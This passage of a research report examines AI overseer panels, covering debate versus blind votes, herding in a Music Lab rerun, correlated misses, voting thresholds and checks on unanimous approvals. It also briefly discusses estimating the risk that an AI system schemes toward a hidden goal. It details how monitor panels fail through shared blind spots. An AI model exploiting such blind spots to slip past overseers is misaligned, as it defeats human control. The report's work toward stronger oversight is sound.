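Part of the reason is that a wrong judge can't adopt the right answer from its colleagues if none of them has it. Among the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong on their own second look, 49.2% had no colleague with the right answer. When a colleague did have the right answer, corrections were more common than harmful switches after Hao et al. adjusted for how many colleagues supported the judge's first answer.

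*SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models as judges and found that the best majority vote was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Every debating panel was less accurate than its strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points.

Other comparisons make debate look worse than they should. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models decide whether 1,189 events had happened, using the same retrieved news and documents. A majority vote of separate answers was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a panel that exchanged answers. Kota attributes the lower accuracy to confident but mistaken judges persuading the others.

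His own counts don't support that explanation. Only 88 answers changed during the exchange, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, but the gap between the two panels is about 81 questions by my calculation. The panels also differed before the exchange. When all three first answers agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time in the separate panel and 80.2% in the other. Different prompts may explain much of the gap.

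Kota's separate panel was right in only 57.8% of its 2–1 verdicts, so on this task, disagreement between judges who hadn't seen each other's verdicts was a good sign that a case needed checking.

### When exchange has helped

Some of the largest gains have been on logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of models puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and one may do either. The models first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time, revising their answers as they went. They decided each character's role by vote.

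| Characters in the puzzle | Puzzles fully solved by the first vote | Puzzles fully solved after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These gains are far larger than any in Batra's or Hao's results. A likely reason is that a proposed solution to a puzzle is easy to check. If one model points out that a supposed truth-teller has made a false statement, the others can verify the contradiction. A judge deciding whether an ambiguous reply is misleading usually has no such check.

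However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from discussion, because it had no condition in which the models retried the puzzle alone, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote. The first vote was also an unusually weak baseline. On the smallest puzzles, the average model solved 35.3% alone, twice the share solved by the vote. Wu's default team combined a strong, a medium and a weak model, so the two weaker models may have been outvoting the strong one until the discussion led them to adopt its answer.

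Some models resisted a wrong majority much better than others. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time, while in one team the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that overturning a wrong majority contributed most to a team's final accuracy, although it rarely happened.

Models with different strengths may also gain from exchanging feedback on less clear-cut tasks. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models answered questions involving cultural norms and then commented on each other's answers. They were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, by an average of 7.05%. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes ChatEval, a system in which models with different roles discuss the quality of a reply. Their scores correlated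 with human judgments roughly 10% to 16% better than a single model's did. Neither comparison includes a vote of separate judges, so the results can't show that discussion was necessary for these gains.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied a task closer to an overseer panel's, in which three copies of one model decided whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. Across six sets of claims, the panel ranged from 8.5 points better than a single judge to 4.4 points worse. Two sets showed a reliable gain, one showed a reliable loss, and three were inconclusive. The single judge was a different variant of the model, so the exchange among the panel's judges may not have caused these differences.

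Ji offers a plausible explanation for why debate might help on one set and hurt on another. Judges that share a model and the same evidence have no new information to exchange, but discussion can still make them stricter or more lenient. Becoming stricter, for example, improves accuracy if they were too lenient and reduces it if they were already too strict.

Carro and colleagues found that the effect of deliberation depended on the panel's composition and instructions. Accuracy barely changed when judges deliberated without having to agree, going from 51.1% to 50.0%, but it fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Most of that loss came from panels whose accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels of different models started out more accurate and benefited from deliberation.

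The case for letting AI judges see each other's verdicts is therefore strongest when the judges are different models, at least one is likely to find the right answer, and the others can check it.

### A running tally and the Music Lab

An organizer can also let each AI judge see how earlier judges voted, without any discussion. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested the effect in large groups by rerunning a well-known experiment on music.

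In the original Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. They divided participants into separate "worlds," and in only some of these could people see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. Different worlds could end up with different hits from the same songs.

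Hashemi and colleagues used 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the models read as titles and lyrics. Each simulated listener had a personal profile and favorite genres. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each model had 17 worlds:

- One world of 1,440 listeners showed no counts.
- Eight worlds of 720 showed the number of recommendations so far, with the titles in random order.
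- Eight worlds of 720 showed the same counts and listed the most recommended titles first.

To measure how far the counts had shifted a world's choices, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*)), summed over the songs.

Here *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in a world with counts, and *q*(*i*) its share in the world without them. Every model's choices shifted. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order and four times when the most popular titles came first.

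These ratios make the underlying shifts sound larger than they are. If two songs would each get half the recommendations independently, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.020 and a 90–10 split gives 0.368. The second divergence is 18 times the first, but the winning song's share has moved only four times as far (own arithmetic).

More capable models were generally less susceptible. Under the stronger influence, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high. Models designed to reason before answering also diverged less on average. Today's strongest models might herd even less, but the experiment did not include them.

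Greater capability didn't reliably help groups recover from a bad start, though. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement, and when the most popular titles came first, their average change was close to zero.

The comparison with people is only approximate because the models read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to assess exactly four songs. Showing that the models themselves caused the difference would require a matched experiment with people.

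There is also no correct answer to whether someone should like a song. Hashemi and colleagues used the independent choices as the standard, so the experiment measures how much visible counts changed the models' choices, not whether the models made mistakes. It probably exaggerates the risk for an overseer panel in one respect, because unread songs could not be recommended, whereas every judge on a panel normally examines the same case. Even so, a live tally gives an AI panel little that it couldn't get from sealed votes, and there is no reason to show one.

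### Setting up an exchange

An organizer who has labeled cases can test whether an exchange is worthwhile by comparing the majority verdict when judges work blind, after they reconsider alone, and after they see each other's verdicts, keeping the judges and the number of rounds the same. If the exchange is no more accurate than reconsidering alone, it has added work without improving the verdict. She should also count unanimous errors, since a small gain in accuracy may not be worth it if more of the remaining errors are unanimous and therefore harder to find.

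If a program, a database or a person can check some of the cases, that should happen before the judges see each other's verdicts, while narrow splits still show which cases most need checking. Panels that do exchange views should not have to reach a consensus. The organizer should leave the judges' names and descriptions of their records out of the exchange. Batra and colleagues found that the same message had more influence when its source was said to have a strong track record, whether or not its argument was good.

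Hiding verdicts until the judges have read each other's reasons, as a human panel might, probably protects AI judges less, because the reasoning alone swayed them in Batra's experiment. Telling judges to think independently is not reliable either. When Hao and colleagues gave that instruction to the copies most likely to change their answers, the copies adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

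If seven judges split 4–3 and then all agree after reading one another's reasons, the record should show both votes. The organizer should still treat the case as a 4–3 split when deciding whether someone needs to check it.

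## Combining the verdicts of an overseer panel

Once an organizer has the judges' separate verdicts, she has to combine them into a decision about the AI system's output. The counting rule matters, but no rule can correct an error that every judge makes. She therefore also needs to check some verdicts by other means, including some unanimous ones.

The procedure below suits panels of people, AI models or both. An outside check is any test, record or document that supplies evidence the judges don't already have.

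| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question, the verdicts judges may give and the counting rule before anyone sees a case | Inferred from the temptation to pick a convenient rule afterward |
| 2. Collect every verdict blind, with reasons, and store the tally | Blind voting is tested; storing the tally is inferred from how much disagreement disappears once judges communicate |
| 3. Run outside checks before the judges exchange anything | Partly tested, on computer programs and factual claims |
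| 4. Send split votes, and a random sample of unanimous approvals, to a further reviewer or a discussion | Tested for split votes; the random sample is inferred |
| 5. After any discussion, vote again blind | Inferred from experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions |
| 6. Report both tallies and the results of the checks | Inferred |

### One objection or a majority

Suppose seven judges review an AI system's outputs. Each judge catches 70% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The panel can stop an output when a majority of four flags it or when a single judge does.

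If each of the seven judges misses 30% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, all seven miss the same bad output with probability 0.3^7, or about 0.02%. The one-objection rule therefore catches 99.98% of bad outputs, while a majority vote catches 87.4%.

Suppose that all seven judges miss the same 20% of bad outputs, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each judge still catches 70% overall (0.8 × 0.875), but the one-objection rule now catches only 80.0% and majority rule only 79.5%. The table also shows the rules in between, calculated as if false flags were independent (own arithmetic).

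| Flags needed to stop an output | Bad outputs caught, independent errors | Bad outputs caught, shared misses | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 80.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 80.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 (majority) | 87.4% | 79.5% | 0.02% |

If the overseers' errors are independent, letting one objection block an output, instead of requiring a majority, catches another 12.6% of the bad outputs. If the overseers tend to miss the same bad outputs, the one-objection rule catches only another 0.5% and still blocks 30% of the good ones. An organizer who chooses this rule for safety may therefore lose good outputs for little extra protection.

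Judges can also share false flags. If all seven wrongly flag the same 4% of good outputs and rarely flag any others, the majority rule's false alarm rate rises from 0.02% to 4%, while the one-objection rule's falls from 30% to 11% (own arithmetic). The majority rule then loses much of its advantage.

A fourth option is to escalate on disagreement by accepting unanimous verdicts and sending every split vote to another reviewer. If that reviewer is always right, the panel catches as many bad outputs as it would with the one-objection rule and stops almost no good ones. But if 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, she has to review about 363 of the 1,000 when the judges' errors are independent, and about 320 when the judges miss some of the same bad outputs. In the second case, she never sees the 20 bad outputs that all seven judges approved (own arithmetic).

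Engineers have long used similar arithmetic for backup systems that fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In their model, components that the auditors share, such as the underlying AI model, cause all of them to miss certain faults. Adding more auditors with the same components can't reduce the fraction of faults that go undetected below the fraction missed for this reason.

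Adding one judge with different blind spots helps far more. Suppose an eighth judge also catches 70% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, but its errors are independent of the other seven. If the panel stops an output when either the majority of the seven or the eighth judge objects, it catches about 94% of bad outputs and stops about 5% of good ones (own arithmetic). None of the thresholds in the table does nearly as well when the seven judges miss the same outputs. The calculation is optimistic because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, even reviewers with no components in common tend to miss the same difficult cases.

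### Setting the threshold

The right number of objections depends on how common bad outputs are and what each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compare rules by their expected loss. For a panel that stops bad outputs, the loss is

share of good outputs stopped + κ × share of bad outputs approved,

where

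κ = (share of outputs that are bad × cost of approving a bad one) / (share that are good × cost of stopping a good one).

Suppose one output in ten is bad, and approving a bad output does 90 times as much harm as stopping a good one. Then κ is (0.1 × 90) / (0.9 × 1), or 10. For the seven judges, the loss is lowest when stopping an output requires two objections if errors are independent, or three if the judges share misses. With independent errors, stopping on a single objection is best only if approving a bad output does at least about 650 times as much harm as stopping a good one. With shared misses, it has to do at least about 124,000 times as much (own arithmetic).

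Li and Hai tested this approach with 28 language models that approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of answers. They used half the items to measure the models' errors and choose a threshold for each panel, then measured the loss on the other half.

| How they chose the threshold | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
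| From costs and each judge's error rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from considering how serious each kind of mistake is. Adding the correlations helped less, although it changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. An organizer without time to measure correlations can still gain a good deal by estimating how serious each kind of mistake is. The researchers assigned the severity values in the experiment, and the items in both halves came from the same four benchmarks, so thresholds chosen this way may do less well on unfamiliar work.

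Li and Hai also point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when judges' errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. The seven judges with shared misses are an extreme example. If one output in ten is bad, about 3.1% of the outputs that all seven approve are bad, compared with about one in 124,000 of those with exactly one objection (own arithmetic). A bad output outside the shared blind spot usually draws six or seven objections, so a lone objection is almost always to a good output. Real blind spots are less clear-cut, but the example shows why a panel's unanimous approvals may need checking more than some of its contested ones.

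### Giving better judges more weight

An organizer can give more weight to more accurate judges. When errors are independent and two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the earlier example, one judge was right 90% of the time, the other two were each right 60% of the time, and a simple majority was right only 79% of the time. The weights are about 2.2 for the first judge and 0.4 for each of the others, so the first judge always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time (own arithmetic).

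Weighting judges helps when their skill differs, but it can't correct an error they all share. Kohli tried it on the nine AI judges whose votes were equivalent to about two independent ones. In the main test, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The gain was small because the judges' skill differed little, with individual accuracies from about 64% to 72%, and because all nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items.

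Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. It lowered accuracy to 70.7% in the main test but raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% in another. The second result was the best of any stable method, but it closed only about 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. A method that used the measured correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than an ordinary majority vote on another.

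An organizer with labeled cases should try weighting each judge's verdict by that judge's accuracy on them, since this takes almost no effort, but adding a different kind of judge or an outside check is likely to help more.

### When a minority should win

A majority can also outvote a judge who has the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated them for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

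The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to overturn the majority:

| Method | Correct overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier was a small statistical model that used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter kept the same position throughout and how often others supported each side's reasoning. GPT-4o found more of the suppressed right answers but overturned even more correct majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters.

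The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each of the six question sets, using the same questions they reported results on. With one cutoff for all six, the gain was 1.1 points. GPT-4o also supplied eight of the 22 features, though the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them.

All 11 overturns on school mathematics problems were correct, but only three of five on commonsense questions were. Other judges can verify a claim that the majority made an arithmetic mistake, but they often can't settle which of two plausible answers is more sensible. An organizer without a trained classifier should keep the majority's verdict unless the dissenter points to something checkable, in which case the organizer should have it checked.

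A different default can be justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other. He et al. treat the harm of a wrong overturn as equal to the benefit of a correct one. If a lone objector is right a quarter of the time, stopping the output is worthwhile when approving a bad output does more than about three times as much harm as stopping a good one (own arithmetic). The organizer needs her own panel's record to apply this rule, because the minority was right in 14% of the splits on one of the six question sets and 47% on another.

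### When a judge says that the evidence conflicts

Sometimes the correct verdict is that the evidence points both ways. A majority vote can easily reject this verdict, because two judges who pick the same side outvote the one who notices the conflict.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied a panel of three AI judges that could label a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted," with an average confidence of 0.96.

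On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the panel gave a one-sided verdict 28 times. Xu examined the 27 of these for which all three votes were available. The judges were unanimous on 14, and on the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side.

A rule that returns "conflicting" whenever any judge says so reduced the one-sided errors from 28 to 15. But the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%, because some of the reported conflicts were false alarms. A single "conflicting" vote is probably better used to send the claim to a reviewer, who can read the passages that seem to conflict.

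Confidence ratings were little help in finding the errors, because the judges' average confidence was above 0.85 on 24 of the 28 errors. Asking judges separately whether the evidence conflicts may work better. Xu asked newer models, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Two other models often failed to report conflicts they had identified earlier, so the question needs testing on each judge.

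Overseers should therefore mark on the ballot whether the evidence points both ways before they give a verdict, and the tally should list "the evidence conflicts" as a separate result. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which no independent reviewers confirmed, so they are better evidence that a majority can hide a verdict of conflicting evidence than of how often this happens.

### Checking agreement as well as disagreement

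When only some of a panel's verdicts can get an outside check, narrow splits are a natural choice. But if most votes are lopsided, they can still account for most of the panel's errors, even if the panel is rarely wrong on them.

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven AI judges assessed 3,241 computer programs. The panel was wrong on about 38% of its 4–3 votes and about 14% of the others (own arithmetic). Even so, 370 of its 569 errors came on votes with wider margins.

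As in the experiment on exchanging verdicts, Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of a fifth of the tests, here always choosing a judge in the majority. This raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, and all of the gain came on 4–3 votes. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so counting them as one vote in seven wasted much of their information. A program that fails any of these tests also fails the full set that defines the right answer, so a failed test should stop the program regardless of the vote. The judges may still find other faults in a program that passes.

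Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, propose a way to decide when a panel's agreement needs checking. The organizer first gives the judges a set of claims known to be false and measures two things:

- The correlation between the judges' misses.
- The lift, which is how often all the judges accept the same false claim, divided by how often they would if their errors were independent.

For the seven judges with shared misses, the lift would be about 900, because all seven miss 20% of bad outputs instead of 0.02% (own arithmetic). Zhou and Lin call a panel high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and the excess of unanimous errors is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Once a panel is high-risk, the same judges use a trusted reference document to recheck each claim that a majority of them accepts.

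They tested the method on three small language models. In one experiment, half the claims were true and the other half contained an altered number, such as a wrong year. The method classed the panel as high-risk for every random division of the claims they tried. The table shows average results for batches of 300 claims. The fourth row is this report's own calculation from their figures.

| What the judges check against a reference | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Claims checked |
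|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Split votes | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| Every claim the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Split votes and every claim the majority accepted | 0% | 76.2% | 211 |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 300 |

Checking only the split votes reduced both false acceptances and false rejections, but it missed every false claim that the judges had accepted unanimously. Checking the accepted claims removed those errors but did nothing for true claims that the majority had wrongly rejected. An organizer with the resources to check both groups should do so.

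The perfect scores depend on having the right reference. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search tool to find a supporting sentence in a test on scientific claims, the judges still accepted fewer false claims (1.6%, down from 21.1%), but they also accepted fewer true ones (29.5%, down from 59.5%). References did harm on claims that contradicted themselves, where the judges accepted 13.8% of the false ones when they checked everything against a reference, compared with 1.3% without references. This is a reason to let a reference overturn an approval more readily than a rejection, at least until the organizer has tried the references on labeled cases.

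The diagnosis only determines whether to turn on the checks. Zhou and Lin found no natural set of claims on which they could show that a panel's agreement was safe to trust without references. A low-risk result can also become outdated if the kind of false claim changes. When they replaced the false claims used for the diagnosis with ones containing altered numbers, a panel that had seemed safe accepted 42.9% of the altered claims.

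Checking a random sample of unanimous approvals can reveal this sort of problem without a prepared set of false claims. If 3.1% of the seven judges' unanimous approvals are bad, carefully checking 100 of them against information from outside the file the judges read will find at least one bad approval about 96% of the time (own arithmetic).

### When the evidence is itself correlated

An outside check may not be independent either. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raise this problem for a task much larger than judging a single output. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Someone must then combine many studies into one estimate of the risk that the new system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

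Ten papers could each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If that assumption is wrong, all ten could be misleading at once. The final estimate could then be badly overconfident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct for that paper alone.

The effect can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming before anyone reads the papers, and a 90% chance that the shared assumption is right. If the assumption is right, each study has a 50% chance of exposing a scheming system, and if it is wrong, none of them can. No study produces a false positive. After ten studies find nothing, a reader who treats them as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 0.06%. The correct figure is about 2.5%, roughly 40 times higher (own arithmetic).

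Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. AI agents may share a model and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods or assumptions. They add that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. The same is true of judges, so an effective number of votes calculated from pairwise correlations can miss some of the dependence.

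Their paper makes an argument and includes no experiment to measure how often this happens. A panel of seven judges faces the same risk if its case file rests on one flawed safety test. Before the vote, the organizer should list what the case file depends on, such as its tests, data sources and main assumptions. Each judge can then say which of these, if wrong, would change the verdict. If all seven name the same test, someone should repeat it by another method before anyone counts the votes as seven confirmations.

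### Panels of people and AI models

Adding people to a panel of AI judges is an obvious way to try to make the judges' errors less alike. Kohli leaves open whether such mixed panels would be more independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model gives some reason to think they might be, since a person who repeats a check shares no AI model, training data or software with the system under review.

Bowkis and colleagues note that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which tends to leave mistakes that people overlook. A human judge and an AI judge could therefore miss the same error for different reasons. People may also review less carefully when AI systems produce a large volume of work.

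None of the experiments above tested whether people on an overseer panel judge better before or after seeing an AI's verdict, so advice on the order has to come from related findings. Deutsch and Gerard found that people conform less after recording their own answers, which is a reason to have panel members answer before they see the AI's verdict. AI judges can conform too, so they should not see the people's verdicts either.

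The main argument for showing the AI's verdict first is that it can save time and draw attention to a fault that a tired reviewer would miss. The organizer can keep much of this benefit by having the person vote first, then revealing the AI judges' evidence, such as a line of code or a failed test, before their verdicts. The person then votes again, and the record shows both votes. To test whether this order suits her panel, the organizer can use labeled cases and randomize whether the person answers each one before or after seeing the AI verdicts. She should look especially at the cases where the AI judges were wrong.

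The panel also has to decide how much each vote counts. If seven AI judges and two people have one vote each and the majority decides, the two people can never stop an output that all seven AI judges approve. With the shared misses from the earlier example, this majority catches about 79% of bad outputs, even if each person independently catches 70%. If the panel stops an output whenever the AI majority or either person objects, it catches about 98% of bad outputs but wrongly stops about 10% of good ones (own arithmetic).

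If stopping the output whenever a person objects causes too many false alarms, the organizer can send each objection to another reviewer instead. Either way, she should report the people's and the AI judges' tallies separately. A combined tally of seven to two would not show that all seven votes in favor came from AI judges and both votes against came from people, a split that needs explaining.

### Signs that a panel's agreement should not be trusted

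Any of the following is a reason to check a unanimous verdict before acting on it:

- The judges saw one another's verdicts, or took a second look at the case, before anyone stored the first tally.
- On cases with known answers, the judges all make the same mistake far more often than their individual error rates would predict.
- The judges use the same underlying model as each other or as the system they are judging.
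- Most of the judges give the same reason, and it depends on one document, test or assumption.
- The ballot did not let judges say that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient.
- The tally leaves out judges who failed to give a usable answer.
- The judges, the system they oversee or the kind of case has changed since the organizer last measured the panel's errors.
- Nobody has checked a random sample of the panel's unanimous approvals against evidence from outside the panel.
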